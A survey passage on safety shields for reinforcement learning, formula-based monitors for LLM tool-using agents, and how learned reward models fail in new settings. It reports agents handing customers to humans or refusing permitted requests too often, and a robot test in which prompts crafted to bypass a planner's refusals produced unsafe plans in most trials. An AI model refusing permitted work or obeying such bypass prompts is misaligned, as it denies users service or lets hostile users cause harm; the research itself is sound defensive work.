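Neither kind of shield let an agent crash, in training or in testing. This result follows from the theorem for simulators that meet its assumptions, so the returns are more informative than the crash counts. With measurement, agents recovered between about half and nearly all of the return lost to the fixed shield's caution, and in the river task the adaptive agent earned a slightly higher return than the unshielded one. The unshielded agents mostly kept crashing after training, 25 times on average in the aircraft test.

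In the river task, unlike the others, the unknown quantity is in the safety condition. The robot can step onto the river safely only at the bridge, which it can detect only from nearby with its lamp on. The adaptive agent learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Without the measurements, it never learned to cross. In the aircraft task, the shield treats the intruder as hostile until observations show that the intruder is following the collision-avoidance rules. The agent can then make a gentler manoeuvre.

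The method needs experts. The case studies required 32 proofs. Software could complete 27 of them with trivial help at most, and an experienced user would need less than an hour for each of the other five. That is modest work for proofs that each cover a whole family of environments, but it doesn't include defining that family correctly.

### When no action is completely safe

If the corridor tilts towards the stairs, any command may fail and let the robot roll one cell to the right. In cell 3 every action might end in cell 4, so the program removes cell 3. It then removes cells 2, 1 and 0, in that order, for the same reason. No state is left, so no shield can enforce the rule, although the same rule was easy to enforce when the corridor was flat.

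If commands fail only once in a hundred steps, the engineer may prefer to accept a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the robot takes that action and behaves as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones, so the risk of an allowed action can exceed the threshold.

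The calculation usually needs a time limit as well. A robot that stays in the tilted corridor forever will eventually have four failures in a row, so without a limit every action has a risk of 100%. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code looks 15 steps ahead and sets the threshold at 5%. With these settings, the shield lets the robot step right from cell 2, which has a risk of about 1% because the next command has to bring it back from cell 3.

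But this shield keeps no record of earlier risks. If a robot made the trip to cell 3 a hundred times, with a 1% risk of falling each time, every step would be within the limit, but the chance of at least one fall would be 63%.

A short lookahead can also miss dangers. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a test in which an agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers more reward but may lead to an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the higher-reward road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, 0.0% were unsafe. In another test, in which the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also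 reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

Pranger and Könighofer's main contribution is TempestPy, a software library that connects shields to the tools reinforcement learning researchers already use. They see the model of the environment as the remaining obstacle. Their software generates models automatically for a collection of grid worlds, but for other environments the user has to write a model and a function that translates the robot's observations into the model's states.

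### Robust shields

The probabilities in such a model usually come from data. Suppose the robot has taken 100 steps on a new floor and never slid. The simplest estimate is that the chance of sliding is zero, and a shield based on it would allow the step right from cell 2. But the usual 95% interval for 100 steps without a slide includes slide rates of up to 3.6%. With 10,000 steps and no slides, the upper limit would be about 0.04%.

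In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the whole interval for each probability to the shield, which uses the worst value in each. They choose the intervals so that all the true probabilities lie inside them at once with 95% confidence. The shield's guarantee holds with the same confidence.

They also solve the problem of repeated risks. The shield starts with a budget, which is the probability of violation that the user accepts for the entire run. It divides this budget among the possible outcomes of each action. Suppose the budget is 5% and the robot in cell 2 steps right on ice with a slide rate of up to 3.6%. A slide would end in a violation, so that outcome uses up 3.6 percentage points of the budget. If the robot stops safely in cell 3, it has about 1.5% left, which is too little for another such step. The total risk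 therefore stays within 5%, even over an unlimited run.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields based on simple estimates earned good rewards but often missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it but earned lower rewards when data were scarce. With very few samples, the intervals could be so wide that no robust shield existed, as happened in a slippery version of Pacman. The paper measures safety over only 15 evaluation episodes for each of three training runs, too few to verify a demanding threshold, so the case for the robust shields depends more on the proof than on the tests.

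Samples reflect the dynamics of the floor where they were collected, so if the dynamics change, the old intervals may no longer contain the true probabilities and the engineers have to sample again. In these experiments, sampling meant querying a simulator in every state, including dangerous ones, which is rarely possible with a real robot.

### Learning the model during training

Brorholt and colleagues do without such a simulator. Their agent starts with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities, and collects data as it learns its task. By default, the program re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

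At first the intervals are wide, so a robust shield blocks almost every action, including untried ones, and the agent can't collect the data that would show them to be safe. The paper considers two remedies. The shield can be optimistic and use the lower end of each interval. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, an optimistic shield allows the action, while a robust one blocks it. Alternatively, the agent can occasionally ignore the shield. By default, it picks at random from all actions, including those the shield would block, in 5% of steps. In two of the five test environments, agents that had to explore within the shield's limits missed better routes. But an agent that sometimes ignores its shield has no safety guarantee during training, which is when unfamiliar dynamics are most dangerous.

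In most of the five environments, the learned shields led to about as many violations during training as a shield with the true probabilities. But a more cautious shield was not always safer. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe under the default robust shield, despite its nominal limit of 5%. The agent had found a mediocre route early on and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals there. The route then looked safer than alternatives the agent had hardly tried, so the shield kept the agent on it. More frequent updates didn't reliably help. In a task where an ant has to get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%.

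The method assumes that the environment stays the same. If a floor froze after 5,000 episodes, the program would keep averaging the new slides with thousands of steps taken while it was dry.

### Learned shields on unfamiliar tasks

The shields so far all use an explicit safety condition and a model that engineers wrote at least in outline. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replace both with learned components in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent trains on many tasks, after which its networks are fixed. It adapts to a new task by using the history of its own actions, rewards and costs, where costs are numbers that represent damage or other harm. The user sets a budget for the total cost per episode.

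The shield uses the same history. Several networks predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield compares the highest prediction with the remaining budget. If the prediction exceeds that budget by d, the shield multiplies the action's probability by e^(−d). With 3 units left and a predicted cost of 5, the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14, so the agent can still choose the action. A stricter version that filters out such actions performed similarly in most environments.

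Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how much the safety margin (the remaining budget minus the predicted cost) can shrink after each action. The new margin is at least the old one minus two error terms, one for the cost predictions and one for the predictions of the next state. The bound is useful only if these errors are small, and on an unfamiliar task no one can be sure of that in advance.

In tests on five benchmarks under conditions that differed from training, the shield achieved higher returns than a strong earlier method in four after a short period of adaptation, with equal or lower average costs in all five. So a learned shield can carry over to new tasks to some extent without anyone rewriting a model. But it adapts partly by learning from costs the agent has already incurred, so something in the new environment has to register those costs.

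The shield mostly kept within the limit across different budgets, with exceptions mainly at budgets close to zero, where even a small cost exceeds the limit. A rule such as "never in cell 4" amounts to a budget of exactly zero.

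## Filling the blanks in a new environment: robots and tool-using agents

The corridor rule, G ¬*cell4*, works only because an engineer knew that the staircase was in cell 4. In another building, the same formula might keep the robot out of a storeroom but let it fall down the stairs. Writing G ¬*stairs* instead makes the formula portable, but the shield then needs a way to determine at every step whether *stairs* is true, which the formula does not provide.

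Someone could mark the stairs on a map of each new building. This is practical for stairs, which don't move, but not for people, wet floors or an open toolbox. Engineers also can't describe by hand what every staircase looks like to a camera, so they usually train a model to recognise stairs. Other propositions also require judgement. Whether a room is a "hazardous area" depends on what is in it and what the robot can withstand, and some recent systems use a language model to decide. In both cases, the formula's inputs come from a learned component, which may make mistakes in unfamiliar places.

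Software *agents* partly avoid this problem. An agent is a language model that acts by calling *tools*, which are functions such as "cancel this reservation" or "write this file". The computer records every call with its inputs and results, so there is no need to infer from camera images whether a cancellation took place.

### Three rules for any building

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a safety system for robots whose plans come from a language model. A user types a request, the model turns it into a sequence of actions, such as driving to a region and inspecting a desk, and RoboGuard checks the plan before the robot carries it out. In the main experiments, its three plain-English rules were to respect privacy, not harm others, and stay away from hazardous areas. None mentions a particular room or object.

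The rooms and objects come from a map that the robot builds as it drives around. The map is a graph of regions the robot can drive to and objects a learned detector has recognised. Its links show which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object.

A second language model receives the rules, the map and a list of the robot's possible actions. It doesn't see the user's request, so a user can't get it to drop a rule. For each rule in turn, it reasons in writing about what the rule means on this map, then writes LTL formulas. Each proposition combines an action with a place or object on the map, as in *goto(region_1)*. If the map shows a person beside region 4, the model might turn "do not harm others" into G ¬*goto(region_4)*.

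A ban is not enough for rules about obstruction, so the model's instructions suggest the response pattern G (*goto(a)* → F ¬*goto(a)*). Under this pattern, a robot that drives to an exit must later go somewhere else. A plan fails if it ends at the exit but passes if the robot lingers there before leaving.

An ordinary program then joins the formulas with "and", converts the combined formula into an automaton and runs the plan through it. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the formula.

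RoboGuard changes its formulas as the map grows. In one demonstration, a user wanted the robot to run into somebody, but the map did not yet contain any people, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot away from them. This small change in vocabulary during the run required no human work. Only the formula changed, while the English rules and the checking program stayed the same.

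Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot always ends up with a plan that satisfies the generated formula, whatever the planner proposed. The guarantee covers only that formula. Some of their test scenes contained a hammer, which the model had to classify as a potential weapon as well as a tool. If it fails to do so, a plan to fetch the hammer for an attacker passes the check. The proof also takes the map as given, and the formulas don't cover dynamics, such as whether the robot can brake in time.

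The researchers tested the planner with and without RoboGuard on 70 harmful requests, ten phrasings for each of seven kinds of behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone. They ran each request in simulation on randomly altered maps of a small indoor space, a large indoor space and an outdoor area, for 210 trials per condition. When the requests were plain, the planner produced unsafe plans in 1.3% of trials without RoboGuard, because it refused nearly all the requests. With prompts designed to get around those refusals, it produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. On harmless tasks, such as finding a place to sit, the robot did equally well with or without RoboGuard.

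These figures are good evidence that RoboGuard resists hostile users in varied surroundings. They are weaker evidence that it protects against honest mistakes, since every unsafe plan in the tests began with a harmful request.

Because the check is exact, the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas. A further test on the office-building maps measured how much safety depends on the way the model writes those formulas. When the model reasoned in writing first, 4.3% of plans were unsafe. When it wrote the formulas directly, 12.8% were unsafe, even with the same rules, maps and checker. Also making its output more random raised the share to 25.7%, but the same randomness had no effect when the model reasoned first. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so a current one might make fewer of these mistakes.

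People also had to reconsider the rules for new kinds of work. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule, since the robot has to find victims, and added "do not obstruct first responders". For a construction robot, they dropped the rule about hazardous areas, which it has to cross. With these changes, RoboGuard let through 2.5% of the unsafe plans that the same kind of hostile prompt was meant to produce, compared with 97.5% without RoboGuard.

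### Which reservation?

Suppose an airline's policy tells its customer-service agent to check that none of the flights in a reservation has already been flown before cancelling it. This looks like a precedence requirement, and the template gives

F *cancel* → (¬*cancel* U (*check* ∧ ¬*cancel*)).

Here are two runs, each with two calls:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | check reservation 17: nothing flown | cancel reservation 17 |
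| Run B | check reservation 17: nothing flown | cancel reservation 52 |

Both runs satisfy the formula, because in each a check came before a cancellation. But in run B the agent cancelled a reservation it had never checked. The formula doesn't distinguish the runs because *check* and *cancel* are only true or false and carry no reservation number. An engineer could write a separate formula for each reservation, as the elevator example did for each floor. But unlike the floors in a building, the number of reservations isn't fixed, so the engineer would have to keep adding formulas as the airline gets new reservations throughout the day.

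The solution is a variable that both calls share. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

∀c: *Cancel*. ∃c′: *NoFlown*. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.*id* = c.*id* ∧ c′.*result* = true.

For every call c that cancels a reservation (∀), there must be a call c′ that checks that no flights have been flown (∃). The check must come earlier (≺), have the same reservation number and return "true". Run B now fails because its reservation numbers, 17 and 52, don't match. The same formula covers every reservation, including future ones.

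The paper uses that version to explain the idea. The airline's actual checking tool takes a list of flights instead of a reservation number, so the enforced formula has to connect three calls. The agent must look up the reservation, check the flights the lookup returned, and only then cancel. Another airline with the same policy but a differently designed tool would need a different formula.

Like the basic precedence pattern, the formula also has the weakness that one check permits a cancellation at any later time. This hardly matters in a short conversation, but an agent that runs for days could rely on an old check to cancel a reservation whose first flight has already left.

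### Checking the plan, then each call

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built around such formulas, starts from a company's existing documents. A language model drafts the formulas from the policy and the tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, checking that there is a formula for every rule about changing data that can be enforced from the record of calls, and write any that are missing.

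When a request comes in, the agent first writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches for the different results a tool might return. A proof program called Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the formulas, gives each tool acceptable inputs and cannot get stuck. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if that was within 24 hours. No path includes the check for flown flights, so Dafny rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool. The agent receives the reason and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the one that came closest.

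The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call just before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record and blocks the call if the extended record would violate a formula. The agent can then consult the plan for another way to proceed.

This monitor is simpler than the shields for robots because it doesn't have to look ahead. For example, an agent that must not cancel a reservation before checking it can always leave the reservation in place. But the monitor alone can't enforce liveness properties such as "after writing a file, read it back". Soteria handles these in the plan, where every path to a successful end must include reading the file, and checks again for unmet requirements when the task ends.

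He and colleagues tested the system with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and terminal commands. The three sets of rules contain 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Preparing each set took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the language model's drafts.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without violating any formula, first without Soteria and then with it.

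| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 → 62.0 | 34.2 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

*Conformance* is the share of tasks, completed or not, in which the agent committed no violation. With Soteria, it was 100% in every case. Without Soteria, it was 58–82% on the airline tasks, 86–90% on the retail tasks and 42–56% on Toolathlon.

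Part of the improvement has little to do with safety rules. In the retail tasks, Opus without Soteria often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. A plan that named the next step prevented this. Ignoring violations, Opus completed 53.5% of the retail tasks without Soteria and 90.4% with it. On Toolathlon, Soteria lowered completion rates for both Claude models. By the same measure, Opus fell from 30.2% to 18.6%.

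He and colleagues also added the components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, conformance was 74% when the agent only wrote a plan, 80% when Dafny also checked the plan, and 100% when the monitor was added.

Planning raises model fees on airline and retail tasks, where the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Fees there were 1.7 to 6.7 times those of an unguarded agent. For Opus, the average airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, which also reduces wasted steps, and all four models cost less to run with planning than without it. The cost for Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43 per task.

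All the results in the table come from a single attempt at each task. A check used five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, with the revision limit lowered to three. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that doesn't verify plans, and the confidence intervals overlap. Soteria's advantage in conformance was clearer, at 100% against 91.2%.

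### Database lookups and contracts

Some rules depend on facts that the record of calls may not contain. A shop's policy might require that refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this with Agent-C in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. Agent-C's formulas share variables between calls, as Soteria's do, and can also query the tools' own data. For the refund rule, a function called *payment_method_same* compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order. Tool developers have to supply such functions, so some of the grounding work happens outside the formulas.

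Before a tool call runs, Agent-C uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the model must generate a different call. When Agent-C has access to the model's internal probabilities, it can rewind to the start of the faulty call. With commercial models, it has to prompt the model again from the start, which uses more text.

On retail and airline tasks, Agent-C reached 100% conformance with all five models tested. It also helped them complete tasks. The share of ordinary retail tasks completed within the rules rose from 25.5% to 53.3% for the open model Qwen3-32B, and from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already better at following the policy. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

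AgentSpec was a baseline here too. Each of its rules has a triggering event, a condition and a response, and according to Kamath and colleagues the rules can't refer to data the tools store. Its conformance on ordinary tasks was between 65% and 86%, although with Qwen3-32B it completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%). In both this comparison and Soteria's, the developers of the competing system translated the policies into AgentSpec's format, so the results reflect their translations as well as AgentSpec itself.

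*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) divides each rule into an *assumption* and a *guarantee*. The assumption states what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as the correct refund limit. The guarantee states what the agent must then do, such as keep refunds within that limit. When something goes wrong, this division helps an operator see whether the agent broke the rule or received bad information.

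The ContrAgent system comes closest to a pattern catalogue because its propositions also have blanks. It has a fixed list of tests, such as "the agent calls tool T", "the result of T matches pattern p" and "the agent has called T at most n times". A language model turns each sentence of a policy into a formula with placeholders, and a program replaces these with tests from the list. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. It also looks for rules that contradict each other, which are easy to miss in a long policy.

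Checking a call requires no model and typically takes less than a millisecond. In live tests on customer-service tasks from seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 32% to 98%. The agent completed 90% of the permitted requests, compared with 91% without supervision. With the procedure in its prompt instead, the agent handled 94% of the forbidden requests correctly but completed only 64% of the permitted ones, because it refused too often.

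### What 100% conformance measures

Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would violate one of its formulas, and the evaluation counts violations of those same formulas. A score of 100% therefore confirms that the monitor works, but not that the formulas express the airline's policy. He et al. report correcting wrongly encoded formulas and adding missing ones while auditing their results, and the earlier set would presumably also have scored 100% when evaluated against itself.

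The published set still seems to have gaps. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As printed, one formula requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed, but no formula connects the amount to the reason. An agent that paid $100 per passenger for a delay would break the policy and still count as fully conformant.

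Other gaps would appear only in a new environment. One Toolathlon rule forbids deleting resources from production systems, which real customers depend on. The formula treats a system as production if its name contains "prod". At a company that calls its production system "live", the formula would not protect that system, and it would block the deletion of a test system called "product-demo". The rule would still make sense there, but its grounding depends on a naming convention the company doesn't follow.

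Two teams can also encode similar policies differently. Agent-C's example rule lets an agent open an order only after a customer lookup has succeeded, and only if the customer it found owns the order. Soteria's retail formulas, as printed, require only that the agent has called some customer lookup before changing an order, and that the order appears in some customer profile the agent has opened. An agent that identified one customer and then opened another customer's profile and order would fail Agent-C's rule but pass Soteria's, so the 100% conformance reported for each system is conformance to a different rule.

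The choice of rules can greatly change a score. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to recorded runs from three customer-service domains, in which each model had attempted every task four times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed no task all four times without a violation. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59% of retail tasks, 26% of airline tasks and 19% of telecoms tasks all four times without a violation.

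A fairer test compares the formulas with somebody else's judgement of what is unsafe. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs that the benchmark had labelled unsafe, and their contracts detected 75.1% of them. To test whether grounding caused the misses, they gave the checker the correct value of the most influential proposition, whether the agent's main action had succeeded. Detection rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the contracts didn't cover the remaining quarter. Soteria's formulas might do better or worse, but He and colleagues report no comparable test.

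### New tasks, new models and new domains

The evidence for reuse within one domain is good. The same 24 formulas applied to all 50 airline tasks, and the same 33 to all 114 retail tasks. Soteria also keeps a library of standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding, that Dafny has already verified and the agent can insert into its plans. In one comparison, 65 of 68 plans passed verification with the library, against 38 of 60 without it.

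Formulas also transfer between models, because they refer to the tools, not the agent's inner workings. When Xiao and colleagues replaced their agent with a weaker model, ContrAgent still handled 98% of forbidden requests correctly with the same contracts. For the prompted procedure, the figure fell from 94% to 45%, because the weaker model did not follow the text reliably. However, the contracts could not make the new agent more capable, and the share of permitted tasks it completed fell from 90% to 68%.

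People and models wrote new formulas for each new domain. Soteria has three sets, Agent-C has separate rules for retail and airline tasks, and ContrAgent has different contracts for each of its seven customer-service domains. Language models can do much of this writing. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules from the policy document, and an agent using them had the same conformance and completed the same share of tasks as with the handwritten rules. The test covered one domain and one agent, and the generated rules contained some unnecessary checks.

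Soteria's lists suggest that templates could reduce the work further, because many of the formulas have the same form: the agent must look something up before changing it.

| Setting | Change | Required lookup | Shared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | cancel a reservation | reservation details | reservation number |
| Retail | return an order | order details | order number |
| Online shop | update a product | product details | product number |
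| Database | update a row | description of the table | table name |
| Email | delete a message | text of the message | message number |

One pattern with three blanks (the change, the lookup and the shared value) would produce all five. Someone still has to know which tools change things and which lookup is relevant. Rules such as "basic economy flights cannot be modified" or "at most three gift cards per booking" have no counterpart in an email program, so they have to be written from scratch. None of the three teams reused one domain's templates in another and measured how much work that saved.

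## Learned reward models outside their training conditions

To apply the rule "look something up before changing it" to an email program, someone has to know which of its tools change things. A reward model doesn't need such a list, because it learns from people's choices what the preferred clips or answers have in common. But what it learns is not written down, so it is hard to predict what the model will reward in another building, on another floor or for another group of users.

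### From choices to scores

The network gives every step of a clip a score, and the scores add up to the clip's total, R. To connect totals with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B as

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Suppose the delivery robot waits behind the ramp in clip A and rolls onto it in clip B. The network scores the three steps of clip A at 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5, and those of clip B at 0.5, 0 and −1, for a total of −0.5. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice, which is about 0.13 if the rater chooses A and 2.13 if the rater chooses B. If 88 out of 100 raters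 choose A, the prediction is about right, and training keeps the difference near 2.

For language models, the "clips" are two answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets a single score.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding 3 to the score of every step would add 9 to each clip's total and leave the predictions unchanged. This is harmless if all runs have the same length. But if a run ends when the robot completes its delivery, an extra 3 points per step could reward it for delaying.

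### The exit and the red tile

The ambiguity is more serious when two things always occur together in the training clips. Suppose raters want a robot to leave a building, and the exit is the only red tile on the floor. One reward function gives 1 point for reaching the exit, and another gives 1 point for reaching the red tile.

| Where the robot is | "Reach the exit" | "Reach the red tile" |
|---|---|---|
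| Training building, on the red exit | 1 | 1 |
| Training building, anywhere else | 0 | 0 |
| New building, on the green exit | 1 | 0 |
| New building, on a red tile under a fire extinguisher | 0 | 1 |

In the training building, the two functions agree on every clip's total, so they predict the same probabilities and receive the same penalties. A few comparisons from a building with a green exit would distinguish them, which no number of comparisons from the training building could do. Without such comparisons, the choice between them depends on which one happens to be easier for the network to learn.

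Writing the formula F *exit* instead doesn't remove the problem, because a detector trained in the same building might also respond to red. But engineers can at least see from the proposition's name what to test.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found this kind of mistake in a reward network. In a small grid world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The researchers trained the network on the correct reward for each move, which is more informative than comparisons. The agent covers the block when it reaches it, so "the agent is on the goal" and "no goal is visible" become true at the same moment. The network had apparently learned to reward the second. Its output was close to 1 when the researchers deleted the block from an image, and close to 0 when they put blocks in both corners and the agent on one of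 them.

The mistake was harmless in one new environment, a world with goals in both corners. There, the network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Reaching a goal still scored best, so agents trained on these outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same network would fail in a world with an object that removes all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

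They also found that a reward network for the video game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display at the edge of the screen. With the display removed, the network's outputs became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. With the display present, the corresponding scores were 712 and 1,746. A reward model can therefore rely on the wrong feature and remain partly useful without it, which is hard to predict from its outputs alone.

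### When actions have different effects

A change in dynamics can cause the same problem even if nothing in the new environment looks new. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this for rewards that may depend on where an action leads. They assume that the learner has unlimited data, but that the data reveal only each action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Demonstrations have this limitation because a skilled driver's choices, for example, show which actions are good on average but not how much each possible outcome contributed.

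Suppose a robot in cell 2 of the corridor steps right. On the training floor, it stops in cell 3 nine times out of ten and otherwise slides to the stairs in cell 4. On a new floor, it slides half the time.

| | Stops in cell 3 | Slides to cell 4 | Average, training floor | Average, new floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −9 | 0 | −4 |
| Learned reward | −1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The learned reward has the right average on the training floor, so the data can't rule it out, but on the new floor it rewards the robot for stepping towards the stairs. Its average on the new floor could be any number L, not just 4, because rewards of −L/4 for stopping and 9L/4 for sliding average to 0 on the training floor and to L on the new one.

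Under the theorem, this works for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The two averages give two equations for the unknown rewards, and these always have a solution because the probabilities differ. If the dynamics change in enough places, the paper describes the learned reward in the new environment as "essentially unconstrained". A network may still learn a sensible reward, as in the two-goal world, but the data don't guarantee it.

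Comparisons can avoid much of this problem. Raters who see one clip of the robot stopping and another of it falling can say directly that the fall is worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length determine the reward of every possible move in the training environment, if raters choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The result depends on raters sometimes choosing the worse clip. If they always chose the better one, their choices would show which clip was better but not by how much.

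However, even ideal comparisons give no information about moves that never happen in training. On a completely dry floor, the robot never slides from cell 2 to cell 4, so the learned reward for that move can be anything. If the floor then freezes, the average learned reward for stepping right can also be anything, as in the theorem.

One remedy is to make the reward depend only on the robot's state, so that being at the stairs scores the same however the robot got there. This removes the ambiguity about outcomes, but it requires that people's preferences really do depend only on the state. Making the reward depend on both the state and the action also removes the ambiguity in theory. But if people care about the outcome, the score for "step right from cell 2" reflects the old floor's slide rate.

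The other remedy is to use data from several environments. Adding data from the floor with 50% slides gives the learner two averages, 0 and −4, and only rewards of 1 and −9 fit both.

### A fresh agent in the same environment

An agent's good behavior suggests that its reward model is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing a learned reward model and using it to train a new agent from scratch in the same environment, with the same task and dynamics. The only difference was that the new agent started out incompetent, while the reward model had been learning alongside a steadily improving agent.

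Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is mostly for forward speed. A program with access to this reward acted as the rater and made 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, with random errors that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Between batches of comparisons, the original agent trained on the current learned reward. The researchers varied its total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new agents on each model.

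More practice raised the original agent's true return but lowered that of the fresh agents. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the clips used to train the reward model. With 8 million steps, the original agent soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good clips. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, mediocre and good running. A fresh agent starts by flailing, and a reward model trained on few clips of flailing gives it poor guidance on how to progress to running.

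The second test shows the mechanism more clearly. A 20-by-20 grid has an inside room, where the agent earns reward, and an outside room, connected by a narrow doorway. The original agent usually stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside room, and single networks sometimes assigned high scores to places there. Fresh agents pursued these high scores. Some did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

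The researchers then trained five networks on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their scores. Every fresh agent now did at least as well as the original one. The networks made their errors in different places, so averaging reduced the false peaks. Averaging hardly affected the original agent's performance, so testing only that agent would have revealed neither the problem nor the improvement.

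An ensemble helps only where its members disagree. If five networks had all learned to reward red tiles, they would agree on red tiles in the new building too. The evidence also comes from simple environments with simulated raters. In a smaller, 10-by-10 grid, extra practice did not harm the fresh agents.

### New prompts and new raters

Language model developers routinely reuse reward models to train new models and to pick the best of several answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well reward models transfer from one set of human or AI judgements to another. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets, and tested each reward model on the other datasets in its category without further training.

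Most of their models learn from a weaker model's judgements. This setup, called *weak-to-strong* training, imitates a future in which AI systems do work their supervisors can't fully evaluate. A small "teacher" network learns from a dataset's original labels and then labels new pairs of answers for a larger "student". The table shows how often the Llama models trained on one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, picked the preferred answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

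| Reward model trained on HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| The same student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but did little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The paper's proposed repair, *anchoring*, adds a penalty during training that keeps the student's internal representation of each answer close to that of the original language model. The idea is that the original model already represents many features relevant to quality, and training on one narrow dataset can distort them.

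Anchoring removed most of the drop in score caused by the teacher's labels. Averaged over all the transfers, reward models trained on one dataset's original labels scored 5.22 percentage points below models trained directly on the target dataset. Ordinary students, trained on a teacher's labels, scored another 1.15 points lower, while anchored students scored only 0.23 points lower. In a further test, anchored students picked the best of four answers 2.2 percentage points more often than ordinary ones.

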